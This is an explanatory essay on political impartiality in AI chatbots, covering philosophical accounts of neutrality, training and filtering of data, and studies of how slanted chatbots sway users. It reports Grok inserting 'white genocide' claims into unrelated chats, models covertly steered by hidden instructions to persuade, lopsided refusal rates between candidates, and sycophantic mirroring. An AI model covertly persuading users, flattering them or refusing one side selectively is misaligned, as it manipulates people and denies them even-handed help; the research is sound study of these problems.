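# Impartiality in AI training and the use of people's conversations as training data

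## What impartiality means and how a chatbot is trained

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Companies train them on very large collections of text, then adjust their behaviour with human ratings and written instructions, and may also use people's conversations with the finished product. Training chatbots this way raises two ethical questions. The first is whether a system that talks to millions of people about politics, religion and morals is impartial, in the sense of treating their views and interests evenly, and what "evenly" would mean. The second is what a company owes the people whose conversations it uses to make a commercial product. The two questions are connected because what some users type and approve of can shape the answers that everyone else receives.

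Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether sixteen-year-olds should be allowed to vote. The chatbot could argue that they should, because they can work and pay tax and so should have a say in how the money is spent. It could present that argument alongside the usual reply, that most sixteen-year-olds lack the experience and independence that voting requires, without giving a verdict. Or it could decline to discuss the matter.

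The balanced answer looks impartial, and often is, but one answer isn't enough to judge whether a chatbot is impartial. A chatbot that declines this question and then writes a spirited essay for raising the voting age to twenty-one is not impartial, even if the refusal seemed fine on its own. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a model refuses only one side's political requests, those refusals can bias the system as a whole. The one-sided answer might be word for word the same for a socialist and a conservative. That would treat the two users impartially, but it's probably not the kind of impartiality people are asking about.

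### Impartial in what respect, and toward whom

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) starts from a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert. On his account, an agent is impartial in a respect R toward a group G if and only if the agent's actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of G gain or lose from them. A claim that someone is impartial is therefore incomplete until it specifies the group and the respect.

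A person can be impartial toward some people in one respect and partial in another. A judge hearing a dispute between a landlord and a tenant is impartial toward them in her verdict if she would decide the same way on the same evidence with the names swapped. She can still acceptably cook dinner for her own children and not for the tenant's. A teacher who marks exam scripts without looking at the names is impartial toward the class in marking. If he then spends his lunch hours with the three pupils who have fallen behind, he is partial toward them with his time, and he may be a better teacher for it. What impartiality requires can also change with the setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She must consider merit to be impartial among the candidates, but she must ignore it to be impartial among her children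 in the care she gives them.

For a chatbot, the group G might be its users, in which case one test is whether a woman who has mentioned her church gets worse help with her tax return. G might also be people the chatbot assesses, such as job applicants whose CVs it reads, or people who hold rival opinions. The respect R could be willingness to answer, length, tone or care with facts. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, for instance by accepting requests from both camps but writing with conviction for only one. Even-handedness, in the sense needed for comparing answers, means giving opposed requests or views help of equal depth, quality and willingness. Impartiality "toward views" stretches Gert's definition a little, since he wrote about people who benefit or suffer and an opinion can do neither. The phrase is best read as shorthand for impartiality toward the people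 who hold the views.

Gert's definition is also purely formal, so an act that meets it is not necessarily good. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a parent who has promised a family heirloom to one of two sons tosses a coin to decide which of them gets it. The toss is impartial but wrong, because it ignores the promise. A chatbot that tossed a coin before each political question and argued for whichever side came up would likewise be impartial between the sides, but few people would want to use it. Judging whether an impartial act is right also requires deciding which considerations should count and which should be ignored.

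The philosopher Brad Hooker, whose work the same entry discusses, distinguishes applying a rule impartially from justifying behaviour impartially. Someone fails to apply a rule impartially when, at least some of the time, partiality leads them away from the distinctions that the rule makes decisive. Even if a rule is applied impartially, the rule itself may not be justified. For example, a company might tell its chatbot to give no opinions on contested political questions, and the chatbot might always follow that rule, while the company's list of what counts as contested is heavily biased towards one side.

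### Neutrality of aim, justification and effect

Neutrality differs from impartiality, although people often use the two words interchangeably. It means not favouring one side of a dispute. The judge who finds for the tenant has been impartial, but her verdict is not neutral in its effect on the landlord. Someone can also be neutral for partial reasons. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), imagines the United States staying out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. A company that kept its chatbot out of politics for fear of losing customers would be neutral for a similar reason.

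Political philosophers worked out the main distinctions between kinds of neutrality while arguing about the liberal state, whose citizens disagree about how to live. In a passage that Fisher and colleagues quote, John Rawls, the most influential of these philosophers, wrote that neutrality may mean the state does nothing intended to favour one "comprehensive doctrine", an overall view of life and of right and wrong, over another. A government breaches this kind of neutrality, called neutrality of aim, when it adopts a policy in order to make some way of life more or less successful. It breaches neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy rests on a judgement about the worth of a particular way of life. A policy breaches neutrality of effect, whatever the motive, if it leaves one way of life more successful than its rivals, compared with some suitable baseline, and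 nothing offsets the difference.

Legislators who give one religion official status because they think it is true breach neutrality of justification. Patten imagines legislators who have no idea whether it is true, and who establish it only because they expect citizens to trust a government tied to the majority faith. They pass both tests of intention, because their aim is public trust and their reason involves no judgement about the religion's worth, yet the country still has an official religion. Patten concludes that tests of intention permit too much. He also finds that the test of effects rules out almost everything, since even basic civil liberties make life harder for dull and unpopular ways of living. Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, agrees that no feasible set of laws could be neutral in its effects on religion. He favours neutrality of justification instead,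 and wants governments to defend laws by interests that all citizens share, such as security, liberty and opportunity.

There is also a practical reason to judge justifications rather than aims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, some theorists made this change because officials' aims are often hidden and mixed, whereas the reasons they give in public can be inspected. Similarly, outsiders cannot see why an engineer at an AI company dropped a source of text, but they can read a published policy. However, the published reason may not be the actual reason for the decision.

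Patten favours another standard, neutrality of treatment, which compares what the state provides to each side and demands from it. If a government taxes the goods that one way of life needs at 15% and the goods that a rival needs at 25%, it treats the rival worse, whatever its aim and even if nobody changes their habits. If a town opens a field to any team that signs up, it treats softball and cricket players alike, even though there may be too few cricketers for a match. For a chatbot, equal treatment is probably the easiest of these standards to check, because a tester can send it mirrored requests and compare the answers, whereas checking effects would require finding out what its readers came to believe.

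Being neutral does not guarantee fairness. Joseph Raz, a leading critic of liberal neutrality, held that someone is neutral in the main sense only if they help or hinder both parties equally and act as they do because the effect is equal. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) recounts a case Raz borrowed from Alan Montefiore, in which two children quarrel and both appeal to their father. The older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out of it or gives each child the same help. He has been neutral either way, but the younger child has good grounds for calling it unfair. Separately, Iwasa argues that no one can be fully neutral, as do Fisher and colleagues.

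### Accuracy and the two senses of "bias"

A chatbot can be accurate and partial at once. For example, it could give five true facts that support lowering the voting age, such as that Austria lets sixteen-year-olds vote in national elections, and leave out every fact that weighs against it. It could also be impartial and wrong, if it misstates both sides' evidence to the same degree. Presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one misleads the reader. This is false balance, which Fisher and colleagues discuss under the name "both-sidesism". Many political questions involve both facts and values. Whether sixteen-year-olds turn out to vote where the law allows it is a matter of record, and a chatbot can be firm about that while taking no position on whether they should have the right.

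"Bias" is the most confusing of these words because it has both a technical sense and an accusing one. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define it as deviation from a standard. Statistical bias is deviation from a statistical standard, such as the true figure for a population, and moral bias is deviation from a moral norm. They cite figures in which women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the population. Whether either is morally biased depends on what the right standard is and how the gap came about, which the percentages alone don't show.

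Correcting one kind of bias, statistical or moral, can create the other. Danks and London describe a system that helps allocate healthcare. If developers train it on accurate records of the present, it may help preserve an unjust pattern, so they might deliberately use data that reflect the distribution they want instead. Those data would be statistically biased, but chosen to make the system morally unbiased. Similarly, a chatbot that voiced each opinion on the voting age exactly as often as it appears in the training text would be statistically unbiased relative to that text. Those frequencies could still differ widely from the results of any national poll, and neither the text nor a poll shows which opinions the chatbot ought to voice. Anyone who calls a chatbot biased should therefore be ready to say by what standard. "Slant" is a narrower term and means a tendency for a model's answers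 to favour one side of a political or moral dispute.

Moral bias can arise without a biased person or a faulty dataset. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes how Toronto-area school boards sorted online pupils into virtual classes by alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The rule was neutral in aim and justification, but its effects fell mostly on one ethnic group. Stinson uses such cases to distinguish where a bias sits in a system from who is responsible for it. Careful people can assemble a skewed dataset, and well-meaning programmers can build an unfair model. Both questions need to be asked at every stage of making a chatbot.

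### How a chatbot is made, and who decides

Training a chatbot begins with text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources: public material from the internet, material the company obtains through partners, and information that users, human trainers and its own researchers provide or generate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, which accompanied a model release in June 2026, lists a similar mix and includes synthetic data, meaning text that computer models produced. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts its datasets at trillions of tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software cuts text. That is too much for people to read, so the company's staff choose sources and write filters. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* says the company leaves out sources that it knows are behind paywalls, consist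 mainly of collected personal information, violate its policies or have opted out. Website owners and data partners therefore also have some say in what is used.

Next comes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Software shows the model a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a slightly higher probability. Over months, the model picks up grammar, facts and patterns of argument. Engineers decide how large the model is and how much weight each source gets, but nobody at this stage decides what it will say about the voting age. The people who wrote the text have the most influence on that, though few of them knew they would. A freshly pretrained model does not reliably answer questions. Given one about the voting age, it might continue the text like a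 newspaper column or an angry forum post.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into a chatbot. Trainers write model answers for it to imitate, and raters compare two or more answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use these judgements, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then use its scores to steer the chatbot toward the kind of answer that raters liked. Companies also write down principles and train the model to follow them. In an account from the time of GPT-4, OpenAI described this part of the work as aligning the model to human values and preferences. The chatbot's impartiality depends a good deal on whose values and preferences these are. Company staff write the rating guidelines and hire the trainers, and raters bring their own opinions when they apply the guidelines. OpenAI's *Approach to data and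 AI* also lists feedback from its employees, from "red teamers" who try to make a model misbehave, and from users whose settings permit it.

After training, a model gets further instructions from a system prompt, a text it reads before the user's first message. Either the company or an operator, a business that builds its own product on the model, writes the prompt and can change it in an afternoon without retraining the model. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison reproduced an example from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It covered a current dispute over export controls and instructed the model to treat it like any other political topic, giving a fair and accurate account and no personal opinions. If the model could not search for later news, it was to suggest Anthropic's own site.

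Once the public starts using the chatbot, data from that use can help train later versions. This user data consists of what people type, upload or rate, together with the answers they receive. OpenAI lists information from users as one of the three main sources for its models. For example, the person who asked about the voting age may have clicked a thumbs-up under the answer that suited them. A setting determines whether that click and that conversation are used in the next round of training. The company chose the default, but the user can often change it.

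## Whether a trained system can be neutral, and whether it should be

People who want chatbots to be politically neutral usually argue from respect for the user. Someone deciding whether sixteen-year-olds should vote is entitled to weigh the arguments herself, and a chatbot that quietly favours one side makes part of that judgment for her. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) describes forming opinions independently as a pillar of liberal democracy. Fisher and colleagues, several of whom wrote the brief, add that it is often hard to know which political view is best and that people can reasonably disagree. A company that trains a chatbot has no better claim than anyone else to have settled such questions.

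The number of users matters too. Few people object when a newspaper columnist takes sides, because readers know what to expect and can easily find another columnist. A few companies run the most widely used chatbots, and one edit to a system prompt can change the answers that millions of people receive. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*).

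Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people on both sides of a dispute. They want a number of widely used models that people who disagree can all rely on. They don't want every AI system to be neutral, and they accept that there are good arguments for systems built for advocacy. On this view, a campaign group's chatbot may argue for the group's cause, but a general-purpose chatbot has reason to stay neutral.

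### Whether slanted chatbots change minds

These reasons carry more weight because slanted answers can change people's opinions. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested this on 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot.) Participants talked with a version of GPT-3.5 that was either neutral or made liberal or conservative by hidden instructions. In one task, they played a mayor dividing leftover funds among four services, and they drafted a budget and discussed it with the model. Democrats who had the conservative model then moved an average of 5.7% of the budget out of education and added 5.5% to veterans' services. Republicans who had the liberal model added 5.0% to education and took 6.6% from public safety. Participants who noticed the slant were no less affected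 by it.

Those models were partisan because the researchers had told them to be. For models that nobody has steered, the evidence conflicts. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues recruited 935 registered US voters and had most of them discuss the presidential candidates over five exchanges with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. Nobody told the models to persuade, but the simulated lead of Joe Biden, then the presumptive Democratic nominee, widened from 0.7% to 4.6%. The researchers could not identify which feature of the conversations had caused the shift.

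Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect with newer models and didn't find it. Their 1,523 participants discussed proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes for three minutes each, then supported or opposed them. Models instructed to argue a side moved people toward it by 10.6 percentage points more than the same models did uninstructed. Without instructions, models the researchers had picked for their lean on the topic had no detectable effect, and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so neither refutes the other, but the later one is larger and probably the better guide to current models.

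Most people don't use chatbots for paid three-minute conversations about taxes. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. This group's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much. In an imagined ballot, these shifts would amount to 1 and 21 percentage points.

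The hidden campaign had few chances to work, because the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and four in ten users never encountered the subject. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it. Covert persuasion on a single issue therefore looks weaker than many people feared. However, the experiment tested only a restrained instruction in the system prompt, and a company could also use post-training to make a model more persuasive. A slant across all political topics would have more chances to appear than a slant on one issue, but outsiders would also find it easier to detect.

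Changing someone's mind is not always wrong, and a rule against affecting opinions at all would prevent a chatbot from teaching people about politics. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers questions, reads balanced material, discusses it and answers again. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss policy proposals with one of six leading models. Opinions tended to shift in the same directions as in earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals, which the researchers take as a sign that the influence was broadly good. However, the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed in the polls but did not narrow after the chatbot conversations.

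### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no system can be fully neutral, whether or not it is worth trying. Each step of their argument rules out some kinds of neutrality but not others.

They point out that the idea of neutrality affirms values such as tolerance and civility. Someone who thinks the state should silence heretics will not find a tolerant chatbot neutral. This seems right, and it rules out any claim to stand outside all values. But a system could still be neutral among people who accept tolerance, and they may disagree about nearly everything else. Near the end of their paper, Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for anyone who accepts that it rests on particular values.

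They also argue that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are views too. A chatbot that proposed seventeen as a compromise voting age would be taking a position, and supporters of sixteen and of eighteen could both reject it. But a chatbot can set out the arguments for sixteen and for eighteen without recommending either, since describing a view is different from holding it. It still takes a position, in a milder form, when it selects which views to describe, and someone who would give twelve-year-olds the vote may feel left out.

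Drawing on Iwasa, they add that doing nothing favours the stronger side, as it did when the father stayed out of his children's quarrel. A chatbot that won't discuss the voting age leaves the existing law with whatever advantage it already has. A company therefore cannot secure neutrality of effect by keeping its chatbot silent. It can still achieve neutrality of aim and equal treatment, because the chatbot can turn both camps away alike without its makers wanting either to win. The effect may also be small, since a user whom the chatbot turns away can look elsewhere, as the younger child could not.

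A system can be neutral in effect or intention even if nobody can prove it. Proof may be impossible, since the consequences of an act are uncertain and nobody can fully know another's intentions, but effects are easier to check than this reasoning implies. In a study by Aldahoul and colleagues, participants who talked with a model that presented both sides had stances statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had no conversation. That result covers short chats on four topics and leaves long-run effects open, but it is evidence about neutrality of effect. Hidden intentions are harder to check, so published justifications and equal treatment remain the better tests.

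The last step in the argument is technical. People choose the training text and rate the answers, often with biases they don't notice. Models also produce answers partly by chance, so a model can be neutral on average but not in every single answer. Human choices make slant likely but not inevitable, just as kitchen scales can weigh accurately even though people chose their parts. This is a good reason to test for slant, and only tests can show how slanted a given model is on a given subject.

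### Degrees of neutrality and eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues quote Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and infer that a developer can still get closer to it without ever reaching it. A model that refuses one party's requests slightly more often than the other's is more neutral than a model that refuses them ten times as often.

This reply assumes that we can measure how far a model is from neutral, though, which is impossible if the political spectrum has no neutral point. Equal treatment can still be measured, because the difference in how a model handles two mirrored requests can shrink to zero even if nobody agrees where the political centre lies.

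The paper proposes eight ways of approximating neutrality and rates each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control over what they can find out.

| Approximation | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output transparency | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
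| Uniform neutrality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reflective neutrality | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| System transparency | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutrality through diversity | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Under refusal, the chatbot declines to discuss the voting age. People are unlikely to misread this, but it frustrates them, and it can do harm when, for example, members of a minority group are trying to find out their rights. Refusals also have to be applied evenly. Potter and colleagues asked 18 models about the candidates' policies, and the models refused 35.6% of the questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies and 16.9% of those about the negative effects of Trump's.

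Avoidance means offering a related fact in place of an answer, such as what the voting age is now. The user gets some information, but may be confused or take the fact as an endorsement of the current law. Reasonable pluralism means setting out all the reasonable views. This gives users the most information, but the answers are long and somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Output transparency lets the chatbot take a side as long as it labels the answer as one-sided. Users can then discount the answer, though it may still persuade them.

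Uniform neutrality, the only approximation with four good ratings, means consistency across many conversations. Users in Texas and California get equally good help with registering to vote, and questions about Trump and Obama get similarly warm answers. The drawback is that the chatbot can't tailor its answers, for example by suggesting a candidate who suits a particular voter. The answers can also all be slanted the same way, as the paper acknowledges.

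Reflective neutrality instead has the system mirror each user's politics. This is neutral only in a loose sense and comes close to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Fisher and colleagues warn that such mirroring may reinforce people's existing biases. System transparency means that the developer publishes the model's known slants and their possible sources. The paper suggests a "political nutrition label" that would break down a model's slant by dimension, such as economic and social questions, and describe the training data and the teams that rated and tested the model.

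Neutrality through diversity would come from a market in which many models with different slants compete. Users could compare them or pick one that suits them, as they do with newspapers. Fisher and colleagues judged in 2025 that no such market existed yet, since most models leaned liberal. This approach would also require people to know each model's slant, and it could help models that spread misinformation find an audience.

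Labels and disclosures help only if warnings protect people, and the evidence on that is mixed. Noticing the slant made no difference in the 2024 budget experiment, but the researchers did not randomly assign who would notice it, so the people who did may have differed in other ways. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) randomly assigned 2,144 Americans to four groups that saw different information, or none, before GPT-4.1 tried to change their minds about economic policy. The model was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. But it was arguing truthfully for the consensus among academic economists, against views that the researchers classed as misconceptions. A warning about bias can therefore make people less receptive to accurate information as well as propaganda.

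### Reasons not to aim at neutrality

Developers who aim for balance risk false balance. In a test of several models, Fisher and colleagues included questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought a chatbot should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, presented several views 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. Readers may dispute whether a direct answer was right, since the declaration is a moral document and the researchers set that standard themselves. But the result shows how a habit of presenting every side can spread to questions where a developer might not want it. Fisher and colleagues also note that the quality of information may differ between political camps, so a developer who insists on drawing equally on both may have to include misinformation.

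Much of this difficulty disappears if a system is neutral only on disagreements about values. Stray and colleagues chose the issues for their study this way, asking whether people favour carbon taxes but not whether the climate is changing. In practice, however, questions about values are hard to separate from questions about facts, because someone who asks about carbon taxes usually wants to know whether they work.

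Some users also want a frank opinion. In the 2024 experiment, 48% of participants asked the model what it thought of their budget, but only about 6% asked its opinion when learning about an unfamiliar topic. People seem to want advice mainly when they have a decision to make. Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. That is a weaker reason to abandon neutrality, because wanting agreement is different from wanting frankness. Stray and colleagues, who define neutrality as equal approval from both sides, found that balanced answers lost less than 10% in approval, on average, compared with one-sided answers that agreed with the reader.

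Another objection is that companies have a right to free speech, which in the United States includes the right to build a chatbot that takes sides. This is a good argument against some kinds of government compulsion, but it doesn't show that a company would be wise or fair to use the right. Readers can think less of a newspaper for printing a one-sided front page, even though it has the right to print one.

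### Rules that depend on the type of question

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) uses different standards for different types of question, whereas much of this dispute assumes that one standard has to fit them all. The researchers interviewed senior experts from fields such as journalism, law and intelligence analysis, and developed a flowchart that first classifies what the user typed and then applies the rules for that type, so the same answer can pass after one question and fail after another.

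Under the rules, if a user asks for an argument for votes at sixteen, a faithful one-sided argument counts as neutral, but refusing to engage with that side does not. If the question contains a false premise or an insulting description, the model should correct it without overcorrecting. If the question is about what people or governments should do, the model should give a balanced account that doesn't steer the user. The model may call an open-ended question complicated only if the content of its answer supports this, so it can't use talk of nuance to hide a one-sided answer. A response also loses marks for treating a weakly supported claim as equal to a well-supported one, which partly addresses the worry about false balance.

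Two experts independently applied the rules to about 160 responses. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, slightly above the team's minimum of 0.67. They agreed less, at 0.65, about which way the failing responses leaned. An automated judge then reproduced the experts' verdicts with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. These figures show that people can apply the rules fairly consistently, but not that the rules are the right ones, and Goldfarb and colleagues say that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere.

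The rule about refusing a perspective is the most debatable. A chatbot that declined every request to argue a political side would treat both sides alike, yet break the rule every time. It would be unhelpful, but it seems odd to call it partial. The rule makes more sense as a precaution, since banning all such refusals also bans selective ones. Even so, a model that writes a brilliant essay for one party and a dull one for the other might pass both times, because testers judge each answer separately. To catch that, they need mirrored pairs of questions, and the team does write companion prompts for such comparisons.

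### A view from everywhere, or from somewhere

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a language model might approach impartiality in a way people cannot. John Rawls asked his readers to imagine choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, talents or religion, so that nobody could tailor the rules to their own advantage. Real people cannot forget who they are, but a language model has no wealth or childhood to forget, and it has learned from the writing of a great many people. Neuman thinks a model might approach impartiality by accumulating identities rather than removing them as Rawls tried to do, and he calls the result a "view from everywhere".

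A model might sound impartial because it reasons without regard to identity, but Neuman cautions that it might instead be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the outlook of educated English-speaking institutions, or using the language of fairness and inclusion that post-training rewarded. He proposes experiments to tell these apart. A researcher could describe a society of invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, give each an income and a level of risk, and ask the model to choose a policy. If its choice changes when only the invented names are replaced with familiar racial or religious labels, the model is responding to the labels. Another test would make a historically dominant group the poorest one and see whether the model still favours the group it usually treats as disadvantaged.

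These would be good tests of impartiality in Gert's sense, because they change who gains and keep everything else the same. But a model could not provide all that the name "view from everywhere" implies. Neuman himself notes that training text is not a democratic sample, since wealthy and literate populations write and preserve more of it, and outsiders often write the descriptions of marginalised groups. Even a perfect sample would show only which moral views are common, and common views can be wrong.

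Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) reply to Neuman directly in *From Bias to Positionality*. They argue that developers sample the supposed "everywhere" from a particular collection of text, and that particular raters and companies then shape the result. They therefore call the view from everywhere "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". They also think "bias" is the wrong word for what language models do. Like Danks and London, they treat bias as relative to a standard, but they argue that open-ended conversation has no such standard. They cite a review of 189 papers on AI bias, of which 82% gave no working definition of the term.

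They prefer "positionality", a term from feminist theories of knowledge for the standpoint from which a person sees and speaks. Social scientists often disclose theirs when they publish. A model's position builds up in layers, from the training text through the ratings and the system prompt to the conversation itself, and the people responsible for each layer could say what choices they made and why. The argument for disclosure is that people already believe chatbots more than they should, that a claim to neutrality makes this worse, and that users who know a model's position can dispute it.

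Murray-Rust and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. First, it borrows ideas that scholars developed to explain why people too often disbelieve marginalised speakers, and it may be wrong to apply them to corporate products. Second, a model can't be accountable for its output the way a person can. They reply that positionality is a tool for diagnosing misplaced trust, and that using it doesn't require treating a model as a speaker.

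Their account of where a model's answers come from is more convincing than Neuman's, and Neuman concedes much of it in caveats. Their case against the word "bias" is weaker, because anyone comparing mirrored requests does have a standard, which is help of equal quality for both sides. If a model writes 800 careful words for one party and 200 perfunctory ones for the other, a tester can call that biased without working out the model's position. Disclosure also does not reduce the slant. A notice that a model leans left on taxes may help a reader who sees and remembers it, but the model's next answer about taxes will lean just as far.

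## How the choice of training text tilts a model

A developer who wants to reduce a model's slant, not just disclose it, can start with the training text. Before and during pretraining, staff choose which sources and languages to collect, what to filter out, how often to repeat each source and when to stop collecting. Each choice changes whose writing the model learns from, though few look political and most have a practical purpose such as keeping out junk.

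### Sources and languages

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers usually add sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia, books and news. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examines who writes these sources. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and urban. For GPT-2, an early model, OpenAI collected websites that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men, and 43% called themselves liberal while 19% called themselves conservative. In a public reconstruction of the dataset, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. The upvote rule let a mostly male and liberal-leaning group influence what the model learned from, even though the rule had nothing to do with politics.

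When a language has little text online, a few publishers can supply a large part of it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, an open collection of web text for pretraining, for state media (news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence). These outlets supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and in both languages more than half of the state media pages came from outlets under government control. In Scottish Gaelic the share was 6.4%, all of it from editorially independent broadcasters. In Chinese it was 0.2%, because there is so much other Chinese text.

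But counting websites misses text that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open collection, for long passages shared with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all those sites would still have collected most of this text.

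### What filters remove

Raw web text is full of repeated boilerplate, pornography and abuse, so developers filter it. A filter can change the balance between groups even if nobody designed it to. Suppose 70% of the collected pages come from one community and 30% from another, and a filter keeps 60% of the first community's pages but only 30% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes less formally. Of every 100 pages collected, 42 remain from the first community and 9 from the second, which changes the split from 70–30 to about 82–18.

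The new ratio is the old ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two survival rates. Here that is 70/30 × 60/30, or about 4.7 to 1, twice the old ratio. Further steps multiply it again. For example, if engineers use the first community's text twice in training and the second's once, the ratio doubles to 9.3 to 1, or about 90–10.

Early audits described how blunt these filters were. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Dodge and colleagues, covers C4, a cleaned copy of Common Crawl from April 2019. C4's makers dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" terms, which could also remove a sexual-health leaflet or a news report quoting an insult. They also dropped pages that software rated less than 99% likely to be English. Rules like that can exclude people who write in English because, according to *AboutMe* (2024), common language detectors can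 overlook English pages from regions where English is not the main language, especially in Asia, even among pages of similar length and topic. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that can reject a page by its web address, without examining its text, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspect words in the address.

Filters for "quality" raise a harder problem, because someone has to define quality. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and Reddit-linked pages from random web pages, and treated text as higher quality the more it resembled the first group. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass as high quality. Among opinion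 pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. The scores did not match ratings of how factual news sources were, or literary prizes, so the filter measured something closer to professional polish than to truth or merit.

Filters probably explain only a small part of the politics of chatbots. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled four open pretraining datasets and used two language models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% had a clear lean. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all four datasets, by ratios ranging from 1.66 to 1, in a heavily filtered dataset, to 2.55 to 1. The models missed left-leaning documents more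 often than right-leaning ones, so the true gap may be wider. All four datasets also leaned the same way on each of eight policy areas, although their makers had filtered them differently. Filtering changed how strongly they leaned on some issues, such as economic policy.

### Repetition and the cut-off date

Developers often give selected text extra weight. Ceron and colleagues report that the makers of OLMo 3, a model with public training data, used 90% of their pretraining computation on a broad web collection and the last 10% on a smaller, more filtered one. This gave the people who wrote the text in the smaller collection extra influence over the model.

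Repetition also happens by accident. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls. Li and colleagues extracted 118 million state-media articles, of which 58 million were distinct. An article that stays free to read for years can enter the collection several times, while one that soon goes behind a paywall may enter once or not at all.

The cut-off date affects the mix of sources a model learns from, as well as which events it knows about. Among the English state-media pages in FineWeb, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in mid-2025. Controlled outlets published far more from 2016 onwards, but the steep climb after mid-2024 occurred because independent publishers disallowed web crawlers. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, but the 2022 classification gives a similar rise,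 from 33% to 82%. State media made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so the effect on a model's general outlook may be slight, though it could be larger on subjects that these outlets cover heavily.

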